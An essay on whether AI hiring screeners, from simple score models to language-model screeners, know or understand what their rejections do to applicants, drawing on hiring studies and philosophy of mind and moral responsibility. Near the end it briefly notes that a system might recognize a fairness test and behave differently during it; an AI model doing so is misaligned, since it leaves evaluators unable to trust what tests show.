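# Whether an AI screening system knows or understands what its decisions do to people

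## What a screening system does, and what knowing the consequences would involve

A screening system is software that sorts people into those who go forward and those who do not, usually by giving each person a score and comparing it with a cut-off. Employers use such systems to screen job applications, lenders to screen loan applications, and hospitals and public agencies to decide who receives care or benefits. These decisions affect people's lives, for example through lost income, care or housing. Whether the software knows or understands anything about these effects is partly a question about minds and partly one about responsibility. On most philosophical accounts, someone deserves blame for a harm only if they were aware of it or at least in a position to be. So it matters whether the machine, the people around it, or neither is aware of the harm.

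Many employers use software to screen job candidates. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a September 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. They found that 63 percent of employers had a recruiting management system, and that over 90 percent used theirs to initially select or rank candidates.

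### One application, from file to rejection

In this invented example, a woman applies for a job as a financial analyst. Her resume shows a relevant degree, six years of relevant work, four of the skills in the advertisement, and 18 months without a job, which she spent looking after her father after he had a stroke. The employer uses a score model, a screening system trained only to predict one quantity from a person's record. The software turns her resume into a few fields, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results.

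| Field | Her value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | −1.30 |
| Relevant degree | yes | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| Years of relevant work | 6 | 0.14 | +0.84 |
| Advertised skills found | 4 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| Months without a job | 18 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| Total (z) | | | −0.36 |

The table has no row for her father's stroke. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which in her case is 0.41. The employer has set the cut-off at 0.55, so the system rejects her and no recruiter opens her file. Without the gap she would have scored 0.63. With a six-month gap she would have scored 0.56, just above the cut-off, and with a seven-month gap she would have fallen just below it.

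Real score models do similar arithmetic on more fields. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built one from the records of a Fortune 500 company that had received 88,666 applications and rejected 95 percent of applicants at the resume stage. Their model used the type and rank of an applicant's university, whereas a recruiter would have seen its name. Many employers use filters that are cruder than a learned score. Fuller and colleagues found that, among employers that used software to rank or filter candidates, 48 percent filtered candidates for middle-skills jobs on employment gaps of more than six months. Such a filter can remove a resume for the gap alone, and it cannot infer the gap's cause.

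The meaning of the 0.41 depends on the target variable, the recorded quantity that the developers trained the model to predict. For the invented employer, the target is past recruiters' choices, recorded as 1 for each earlier applicant whom a recruiter invited to interview and 0 for everyone else. Her score therefore estimates how likely a recruiter would have been to invite someone with her record, not how well she would do the job. If past recruiters distrusted gaps, the −0.05 in the table reflects that distrust. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) says that predicting a human judgment instead of an external measure is perhaps the most important way for bias to enter when developers choose what to predict.

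The alternatives also have problems. Employers want to predict "employee quality", but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out that nobody can measure it directly, so engineers use a proxy such as performance review scores. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a company treats rarely being late as the sign of a good employee. People with an immigrant background, who are on average poorer and live further from work, then do worse even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Li and colleagues predicted whether the firm would hire the applicant after an interview. Among interviewed applicants, that outcome was almost unrelated to how strongly the recruiters' pattern of choices favoured them, so predicting who will be hired is different from predicting recruiters' choices.

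Li and colleagues also write down what the firm gains from each decision. Let Y be 1 if the firm would hire the applicant after interviewing her and 0 if it would not, and let c be the cost of an interview. Then:

payoff = Y − c if the firm interviews her, and 0 if it does not.

This scheme assigns every rejection a value of zero, whether the applicant finds a better job the next day or loses her flat. The formula is meant to describe only the firm's interests, so a system built to maximize it has no use for information about her later life. The firm also does not learn whether rejecting her was a mistake by its own standards, because it has hiring outcomes only for the people it interviewed.

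The same study included another model, which favoured applicants for whom its estimate was uncertain, so that the firm would learn more about unfamiliar kinds of resume. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3 percent of the people this model selected, compared with 9.4 percent under the human recruiters and 4.2 percent under the ordinary score model. These are simulations on past data, but they give a reason not to infer what a system knows from its results. Changing what the firm wanted to learn changed the prospects of whole groups, though neither model had any information about what a rejection does to anyone.

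The invented applicant spends four more months applying elsewhere, uses up her savings, takes part-time work in a shop and gives up on analyst jobs. The employer's records contain an application, a score and a date. Her story is plausible. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, long-term unemployed people who had applied for jobs had made an average of 44.2 applications in five years and received an average of 1.2 offers of full-time work.

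### A screener that reads the file

A language-model screener uses a general language model, the kind behind chatbots, to read the file as text and make or recommend a decision. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use these models without adapting them to hiring, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to get.

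*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of the instructions such a model receives. Under these instructions, the model must act as a neutral evaluator, reason step by step, and use six criteria covering experience, industry, skills, seniority, job titles and education. It must not judge by race, gender, family status or similar traits. It must also give more weight to recent experience, which would count against the invented applicant. The sample does not mention what happens to a person who receives a low rating.

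Suppose an applicant has written "career break to care for a parent" on her resume. The language model receives those words as input, while the score model receives the number 18. If someone asked the language model what a rejection would mean for her, it could produce a sensible paragraph about lost income and a longer gap in employment, but nobody asks it this in routine screening.

Some systems fall in between. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model only converts the resume and the job description into two lists of numbers, and the software then computes how similar the lists are. That system contains a language model but doesn't describe anything. You also can't tell from the decisions alone which kind of system made them. For example, Anzenberg and colleagues converted both the language models' ratings and the output of Match Score, their company's own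 score model, into a pass or a fail by cutting at the median.

On roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidate and job, Match Score would rank a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best language models. The comparison comes from Eightfold, the company that makes Match Score, and it tested a model trained on hiring data against general models that had received no examples, so there is some reason to doubt the size of the lead. Still, a scoring model can be good at its task without being able to write a sentence about rejection, and a language model's ability to write fluently about rejection doesn't show that it selects candidates accurately.

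A language model's statements about applicants are also separate from its ratings of them. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) leaned towards agreeing that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as candidates without one. The authors knew of no published study that had directly established whether this is true. Even a model that agrees with the claim may mark down a resume with an 18-month gap, and one would have to give it the resume to find out.

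Both kinds of system are goal-directed in a thin sense. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts as intelligent any "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals", and explicitly leaves open whether such systems have mental properties. A system is goal-directed in this sense if its outputs are selected because they raise some measure of success, which does not imply awareness. For the score model, this selection happens in training, when an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. After that the weights stay fixed, and when the applicant's file arrives the software only multiplies and adds. Developers train a language model to continue text and then to give answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks, and the employer supplies the particular goal in words. If an employer added an instruction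 to flag cases of hardship, the language model's output would probably change the same day, whereas the score model would need a new field, new records and new training.

### Four meanings of "it knows the consequences"

In the weakest sense, a system knows the consequences of its decisions if it contains usable information about them, such as that rejected applicants may lose income or stop looking for work. Reading the table of a small score model shows that it contains no such information. A large neural network is harder to inspect because even its programmers may not know which patterns it uses, so researchers would have to test what information they can extract from it. A language model meets this weak standard if it correctly answers a question about the consequences. Researchers would need a different test to find out whether the information played any part in a decision. They could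 change the stakes described in an applicant's file, leave the qualifications alone, and see whether the recommendation changes.

Prediction demands more, because the system would have to forecast what the decision does to this particular applicant. It would have to estimate, for example, how likely she is to be out of work in six months if the employer rejects her, and how likely if it invites her to interview. The difference between the two is the effect of the decision. A general remark that rejection is discouraging is not a forecast. The evidence would be a long run of forecasts that, when checked against what later happened to the applicants, were more accurate than guesses from overall averages. The employer currently keeps no such records, but it could. Applicants who score 0.54 and 0.56 are much alike apart from the decision, so following both groups for a year would give a fair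 idea of what rejection does.

A system can predict well without understanding. Understanding here means grasping how things depend on one another well enough to explain them and to answer what would happen if they changed. A system that understood a rejection could explain how its effects would differ if the applicant had a year's savings, or if her right to stay in the country depended on a job offer. A single good paragraph is weak evidence of this, since a language model has trained on many paragraphs about unemployment. Correct answers across many altered cases, including odd ones, would be stronger evidence, particularly if they stayed correct when the questions were reworded. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave six open language models resumes with the same evidence of competence but different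 wording, structure and polish, and the screening decisions did not stay stable. Their test concerned qualifications, not consequences, but a model that is sensitive to presentation when judging qualifications may well be sensitive to it when answering questions about consequences.

Moral understanding is a grasp of why a consequence counts for or against an action. An example from the philosopher Susan Wolf shows how someone can know the consequences without having this grasp. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be a tyrant like his father. He imprisons and tortures people and presumably knows very well what this does to them, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. In hiring, moral understanding would include seeing that the applicant's hardship is a reason to look at her file again or give her a proper explanation, but perhaps not a reason to prefer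 her to a better-qualified person who needs the job just as badly. Evidence for it would be reasons that fit the case, carry over to unfamiliar cases, and affect what the system recommends. Philosophers disagree about whether any pattern of outputs could be enough.

Tests of a screener's quality do not measure whether it knows the consequences of its decisions. Castleman and colleagues made pairs of resumes in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better candidate in 96 percent of the pairs. A screener could score 100 percent on this test without having any information about what happened to the people it turned away.

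### Control, knowledge and culpable ignorance

Since Aristotle, philosophers have commonly set two conditions for holding someone responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that you must have acted with a sufficient degree of control and known what you were doing. The first is the control condition, and the second is the epistemic condition. The epistemic condition usually covers both what the agent was aware of and what the agent should have been aware of, but it also has a formal version, about what a system must represent to reach its goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers treat the two conditions as distinct, while a few regard knowledge as part of control.

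On one influential account, control means acting from a process that responds to reasons. The score model responds to very few. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze observes that a computer can only process the data it is equipped to receive. A recruiter who heard about the stroke might have disregarded the gap, but the software gives the applicant nowhere to mention it. The recruiter has no control over a rejection she never sees. The managers who picked the target variable and set the cut-off at 0.55 do have control over how the system treats this applicant and everyone like her.

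*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the epistemic condition with the example of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To deserve blame, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, its moral significance and its consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do otherwise.

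Many philosophers think blame requires only true belief about what one is doing, not knowledge, because of cases like one from Gideon Rosen. A man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He had no good grounds for believing that the powder was real, so he did not know it was, but he is no less to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports that philosophers tend to analyse foresight of consequences in the same way, though they disagree about how exact the belief must be. If John's action leads to a broken arm, some require him to have foreseen a broken arm, others only that someone might get hurt. This disagreement matters a lot for the hiring screen, because nobody at the company foresaw that this applicant would end up in a shop, but anyone there could have believed that some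 of the people it rejected would suffer for it.

Philosophers also disagree about what awareness of an act's moral significance requires. Some hold that a person must believe the act is wrong, while others hold that they need only be aware of what makes it wrong, such as that it will hurt someone. If the second view is right, a system that correctly predicted the harm to an applicant might meet this part of the condition without any moral understanding, provided that a machine's prediction counts as awareness. Coeckelbergh assumes that no AI can "know" in the sense of being aware, but he says he does so to get on with other questions, so his paper is not evidence for that claim.

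Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief must be in mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she wasn't thinking about the allergy. A language-model screener that could describe the effects of rejection, but isn't asked to, looks a little like the babysitter, provided the model has beliefs at all.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John threw away the manual for the gym's equipment without reading it, or ignored a sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and that he may be to blame for the fall as well. Holly Smith calls such an earlier failing a "benighting act". Managers have many chances to commit one in screening, such as by buying the software without asking how it treats gaps, or by declining to follow up any of the people it rejects. Employers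 as a group are not very ignorant in any case. Of those surveyed by Fuller and colleagues, 88 percent said that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they did not match the exact criteria, and 94 percent said so for middle-skills jobs. These employers were admitting to errors rather than to causing hardship, but they could easily infer the hardship from the errors.

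Michael Zimmerman and others object that if blame requires awareness, the manager is to blame for not asking only if she was aware at the time that she ought to ask. If she was not, her blame must depend on an earlier failing, to which the same requirement applies. By this argument, a great many people are not to blame. Opponents reply that being able to find out is enough. The requirement about consequences is usually similar, in that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

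### Blame, answerability and liability

A thing can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a young child. The score model helped cause the applicant's rejection, but it would be to blame only if it met the conditions above and so deserved resentment, criticism or perhaps punishment.

Philosophers use "answerability" in several ways; Coeckelbergh uses it to mean a duty to give reasons to the people a decision affects. The invented applicant can fairly ask why the company rejected her, even if the manager who installed the system took every reasonable care and deserves no blame. Telling her "You scored 0.41" would be a poor answer, because the manager would have to say what the score predicts, why a gap lowers it, and why the company thinks that is a good reason to turn someone away. Goetze,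 on the Blog of the APA, compares developers and employers to the parents of a child who has misbehaved. Others may not blame the parents as if they had done it themselves, but still expect them to explain, apologize and put things right. Goetze adds that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, its makers and users should replace it.

Legal liability is different again, because a legislature or a court can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong. Makers of hazardous materials can be liable for the harm their products do even if they were careful. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, proposed the same strict liability for software developers. Under such a rule, the applicant could win compensation without proving that anyone at the company knew what the rejection would do to her. The rule would not settle who, if anyone, was to blame. Philosophers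 use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

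## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can understand human stakes

Almost nobody would say that the score model in the invented example understood what it did to the applicant. Philosophers who agree on that give different reasons, some of which would rule out understanding in every computer program and others only in simple ones. The difference matters most for the language-model screener, which can write a sensible paragraph about what a rejection means.

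### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a program cannot understand anything comes from *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) by John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. A language-model screener does something similar if it reads that an applicant left work to care for her father and answers that she is probably short of money.

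Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He can't read Chinese, but he has an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out when certain others come in, going only by their shapes. The people outside are handing in stories and questions, and he hands out answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't know that there are any stories. The argument has four steps:

1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
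2. He does not understand the stories.
3. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding them.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks, so it does not understand them either.

In a later text, Searle argues more generally that a program is not enough to produce thought, because it consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, and such rules cannot by themselves give the symbols a meaning. He still holds that a machine can think, since he counts the human brain as one, and he accepts that people might one day build another with the same power to produce thought, perhaps from different materials.

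A clerk in a room like Searle's could work out the invented applicant's score. If someone replaced the field names with Chinese characters, he could still multiply, add and arrive at 0.41 without learning that the numbers described a woman or a job. This is obvious without a thought experiment, because the score model never answers questions about the applicant's life. The language model does, but in principle a clerk could do its arithmetic by hand too. If each word took ten billion multiplications, one for each weight, and he did one a second, a single word would take him more than 300 years. He would eventually produce the paragraph about lost income without knowing what it was about.

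Searle presented the example to AI researchers and labelled their replies by university. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

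Some defenders respond that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd because, he says, the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

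Searle's answer to the systems reply rests on a doubtful assumption, that if the man does not understand Chinese, no process inside him does. When asked about the hamburger in English, the man can say nothing, but when asked in Chinese, he gets every detail right. He might behave this way if he had two separate stores of understanding, and his sincere report that he understands nothing comes from the English-speaking side. Our intuitions about the case may also be poor, because we picture a man with a notebook rather than one who needs three centuries to produce each word. Searle is right, however, that the systems reply offers little positive evidence of understanding beyond the good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. His example shows that the person carrying out the steps need not understand them, but it leaves open whether something else in the system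 does.

Part of the disagreement is about what understanding is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject Searle's account of how understanding and consciousness are linked might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. On that view, the language model could understand what losing a job involves without being conscious. This doesn't support the claim that the score model understands, because its weights, records and cut-off together still can't be used to answer questions about anybody's life.

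In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer sits inside a robot whose camera and working limbs connect its symbols to real hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

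For a screening system, the closest equivalent to a camera would be follow-up records, such as an update from the employer every six months on which rejected applicants had found work. Searle would regard these records as more symbols. A supporter of the robot reply can answer that Searle is again looking for understanding in the man, when he should look at the connection between the symbols and the world. A symbol that changes reliably with people's employment, and that affects what the system does next, may be about employment. Screeners without follow-up records lack this connection. The score model has no field for later employment, and the language model is connected to unemployment through what people have written about it. So even someone who accepts the robot reply has a reason to doubt that these systems understand the stakes, though an employer could remove that reason by supplying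 follow-up records.

Another reply is that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour, so we should judge a computer by the same test. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He agrees that we would naturally attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a program accounted for everything it did.

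### Beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the idea that there is something further to find behind the behaviour. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe his "intentional stance" as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because for some systems this is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do. As an argument about machines, it goes like this:

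1. We ascribe beliefs and desires to people in order to explain and predict what they do.
2. The same method predicts some machines better than any other practical method.
3. Having beliefs consists in being reliably predictable in this way.
4. Those machines therefore have beliefs.

Searle would reject the third step. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle replies that if this is so, minds are everywhere, and the theory can no longer explain how a mind differs from a thermostat or a liver. A supporter of the intentional stance can answer that attributing beliefs to a simple thermostat adds nothing, because "It turns on the heating below 19 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat does.

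The same test works on the score model. Saying that it believes people with long gaps are weak candidates correctly predicts that a longer gap will lower the score, but the table of weights lets us calculate by exactly how much. Ascribing this belief also wrongly suggests that the model could make an exception for the father's stroke, as a recruiter with that belief might. Nine more advertised skills on the resume would completely cancel the gap's effect on the score, whereas a person would usually still have doubts about the gap.

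Ascribing beliefs about the stakes to the score model is even less useful for predicting its scores. Your predictions stay the same whether you assume the model believes a rejection will hurt the applicant or delight her. So even on a theory of belief that machines can easily satisfy, there is no reason to ascribe any belief about the stakes to the score model. This conclusion does not depend on Searle or on any view about consciousness. A much larger score model might be too complicated to predict by hand, and "it thinks she is a risk" might become useful shorthand. But ascribing a belief about her later life to the model would still not improve predictions unless its scores varied with that belief.

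The language model is different because nobody can predict its sentences by working through its weights. We can quickly and fairly well predict what it will write about unemployment by supposing it believes that people who lose a job may fall behind on the rent. But supposing that a system has a belief should also help to predict what it does. Models in *BiasLab* tended to agree that employment gaps make no difference to performance. If such a model still marks down resumes for gaps, supposing that it believes this predicts its answers but not its ratings. A follower of Dennett would then have to say that the model has the belief only partly or only in some settings. People are inconsistent in this way too, so a single mismatch would not settle whether the model has the belief.

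Freire and colleagues warn against inferring underlying capacities from performance. People can see a mind on very little evidence. In a classic animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, viewers saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect with text, in which people see a mind in fluent sentences as they might see a face in a cloud. This is a good objection to ascribing beliefs because of how a paragraph sounds, but it is weaker when the ascription keeps helping us predict new cases correctly, as ascribing fear to a triangle does not.

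### Whether understanding requires caring

The philosopher John Haugeland thought the main difference between computers and people was that computers "don't give a damn". Neither the Chinese room nor the intentional stance depends on whether anything matters to the machine.

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, presents his argument alongside examples of texts that are hard for a computer. One is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". The grammar allows either the raincoat or the bathtub to be wet, and a reader needs common sense to choose. Another is a comic tale about Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and then breaks loose, he falls on his back, and he is proud to see the moon in the sky where it belongs. To get the joke, a reader has to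 keep track of both what is happening and what Khoja thinks is happening. Haugeland's deepest category, "existential holism", concerns the reader's own sense of self. Stated in steps:

1. Some events matter because they enlarge or diminish a person's sense of who they are.
2. To understand such an event, one needs a self for which things can go well or badly.
3. A computer has no such self.
4. A computer therefore cannot understand such an event.

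The argument fits the invented applicant well. Besides losing income, she gives up on being an analyst, and a list of her financial losses would leave that out.

*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues more broadly that any understanding depends on caring and the capacity to take responsibility. It criticizes "additive" theories, which treat understanding as one ability and caring as an extra that a being may or may not have. If the article is right, the language model doesn't fully understand even the sentence about the raincoat.

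Language models now usually get sentences like that one right, which is a problem for the sweeping version. If a system can work out what was wet without caring about anything, perhaps it can also work out why a rejection is humiliating. A defender can insist that getting the right answer is not yet understanding, but then the hard texts no longer support the argument, and it merely assumes that understanding requires caring. The narrower version is more plausible, because someone who cares notices things without being asked. A recruiter who cared about the applicant might stop at the words "career break to care for a parent" even if her instructions covered only skills and experience. One could test whether a language model ever does this, although a developer could also train it to add a remark about hardship to every such file.

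Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Toronto, draws a related distinction between two kinds of intelligence. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, he uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, in both older AI and newer deep learning systems. The University of Toronto describes what he calls "judgment" as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith argues that judgment needs such commitment, that computers only reckon, and that more reckoning does not produce judgment.

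The score of 0.41 is a clear case of reckoning. The language model's rating may come with several paragraphs of reasons that read like deliberation, but Smith would ask what the system is committed to. If the employer replaced the criteria tomorrow, the model would probably write equally good reasons for its new ratings. That is some evidence for Smith's view, though a human recruiter might do the same to keep her job.

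Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealized. She accepts that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but thinks it tells us less than Smith supposes about when and how to use AI. In hiring, for example, an employer that discards every resume with a gap of more than six months is not exercising judgment in Smith's sense, whether a person or a program applies the rule. The realistic comparison is often between software that cannot judge and people who could but don't. One advantage of using people is that somebody can ask them to stop and think about a particular applicant.

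### Moral understanding and the capacity to suffer

Suppose a manager tells a recruiter that it is unfair to mark down applicants who took time off to care for a relative. If the manager is reliable, the recruiter may now know that it is unfair without understanding why. Alison Hills, a moral philosopher at Oxford, defines moral understanding as a set of abilities beyond such knowledge. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons that support it, and do the same in similar cases. To have this understanding, the recruiter would need to be able to work out for herself whether the point about carers also applies to an applicant who spent 18 months ill or travelling.

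The score model has none of these abilities. A language model produces the kinds of answers that Hills's definition calls for, and tests of moral competence can measure how reliable those answers are. Her list of abilities does not mention feelings, so it seems to allow for a machine that understands morality but feels nothing, unless only a conscious being can draw a conclusion.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that there is no such room. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and save lives, and it would feel neither guilt nor joy about any of it. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in the limited tasks they perform, such as selecting job candidates. By sentience she means the capacity to feel at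 least pleasure and pain. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons, which requires understanding why they matter.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
3. Algorithms do not feel anything.
4. Algorithms therefore lack the understanding that moral agency requires.

She gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. She argues that the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She would presumably also say that a language-model screener told by an employer to flag cases of hardship might flag the right files, but that nobody's hardship would matter to it.

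Véliz admits that she cannot prove the third step, any more than she can prove that rocks feel nothing. She places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient, and suggests that feeling may require a living body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats. Few people would dispute the third step for a score model with four weights. Most of the disagreement is about the second step.

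Véliz herself allows that someone who has never given birth can empathize with a woman in labour, so a person need only have felt some pain, not the same pain. But if someone who has only had a toothache can understand childbirth through imagination and description, it is less clear how much having had the toothache contributes. Much of what happened to the invented applicant was not pain in any case. You can learn a lot about what losing a flat involves from facts about rent, deposits and waiting lists. Experience probably adds a sense of how bad it is and a motive to prevent it. Véliz follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without feelings. That gives her a good case that a being without feelings would lack moral motivation, but a weaker one that it could not know what harm is.

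Véliz also makes an argument that does not depend on sentience. A programmer who wants an algorithm not to make people suffer might program it not to make them cry, but vaccinating a child is right even though it makes the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm will still follow a stand-in for morality that fails in the next unforeseen case. Score models have the same problem. If the employer retrained its model to predict whether rejected applicants were in work a few months later, the invented applicant's part-time job in a shop would count as a good outcome.

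Some of Véliz's other claims fit score models better than language models. She writes that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. A language model's output does change in response to a good argument, although it may also change in response to a bad one. She also argues that algorithms cannot assess the goals that people give them. In her example, software finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements, without assessing whether preying on them is right. If someone asked a language model whether that was right, it could produce a detailed criticism. Véliz could reply that producing a criticism is not the same as being moved by it, which brings the argument back to motivation.

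The philosopher James Moor distinguished machines that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz claims that the two categories are the same, because nothing without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. This is partly a prediction about what machines will be able to do, so experiments could count against it.

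A functionalist would object that a machine is a moral agent, whatever it feels, if it responds appropriately to moral reasons, keeps harm low and changes its behaviour after criticism. Véliz replies that engineers may never build such a machine, and that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame. The second point is a reason to be careful about what we call algorithms, but it isn't evidence about what they understand.

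### The comparison with psychopaths

Another objection to Véliz is that algorithms fall short only because they are not yet intelligent enough. She answers that psychopaths have general intelligence, and some have a higher IQ than most people, but they lack remorse, guilt and sympathy for their victims. They can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is right or wrong, but the philosopher Neil Levy concludes that they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Since they are also not responsible for being that way, he thinks we should not regard them as full moral agents. The philosopher Michael McKenna describes them as "incapable of moral understanding altogether".

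A language-model screener could be described the same way, because it can state the rules and explain their purpose, but there is no clear sign that the purpose motivates it. The comparison does not fit the score model, which cannot state a rule.

If Levy and McKenna are right, moral understanding requires more than intelligence and knowledge of the rules. But psychopaths can feel pain, so this view suggests that they lack moral emotions rather than sentience. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and that a being with no experiences could not feel guilt or compassion. She also cites research linking higher pain tolerance to greater callousness, and suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people. This correlation fits her view, but a third factor could cause both traits.

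Like JoJo, the dictator's son, a psychopath may know the consequences of his actions very well. A callous swindler can predict which threat will frighten his victim, even though he doesn't care about the victim's fear. If a language model could predict equally well what would happen to applicants, its lack of guilt would be no reason to deny that it made those predictions. But the swindler ignores the harm because he wants the money. Whether a language model wants anything is disputed, and it may fail to mention hardship for some other reason, such as not having been asked about it.

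### Understanding principles of justice without sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from justice instead of pain. They use a conception of the person from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom citizens count as full and equal members of society because they have two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. The sense of justice has three parts, which are understanding the principles of justice, applying them, and acting from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue as follows:

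1. In Rawls's sense, to understand the principles is to know their content and the general beliefs about people and institutions that justify them.
2. Schools can teach this to every future citizen, so it cannot require deep philosophical insight.
3. Applying the principles means using this knowledge on a particular case, such as whether a policy violates a group's basic liberties.
4. Both are cognitive capacities, and neither obviously requires experiences of any kind.

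Acting from a principle is harder to explain without feelings, because it seems to require the right motive. Someone who is fair only when it suits her acts in accordance with fairness but not from it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that Rawls needed reliability here, meaning that a citizen acts from the principles if she would keep to them even when breaking them would serve her interests. Researchers could test this in a machine, for instance by placing it in the majority in one simulated vote and the minority in another, then checking whether it applied the same principles in both. Nobody can run such experiments thoroughly on a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognize the test and behave differently during it.

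For a language-model screener, the principle might be that employers should not penalize time spent caring for a relative. The model would have to explain why, and recognize that the principle covers the applicant's 18 months even if her resume says only that her father was ill. It would also have to follow the principle when the employer's instructions favoured recent experience.

The score model shows why reliability alone is not enough. If the developers set the weight on gaps to zero, the invented applicant would go forward. The model would treat carers fairly in every file, regardless of any temptation, but it would not understand fairness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can exclude it because it fails on understanding and application. Their account therefore depends on whether a machine can have those two capacities, and for this they rely on a modest definition of understanding.

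That definition also limits how far they disagree with Véliz, because it requires a working knowledge of principles, while she requires a grasp of what harm is like. Rawls designed his conception to avoid disputed theories of the mind, so the fact that it doesn't mention sentience is not evidence that a being without sentience could understand suffering. They instead ask sceptics why a reliable ability to grasp, apply and act on moral considerations should matter less without feeling. Véliz would answer that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. They cite a growing body of work on their side, including Semler's argument that AI systems may have moral understanding and Simonelli's account of conceptual understanding without sentience, and note that there are just as many critics.

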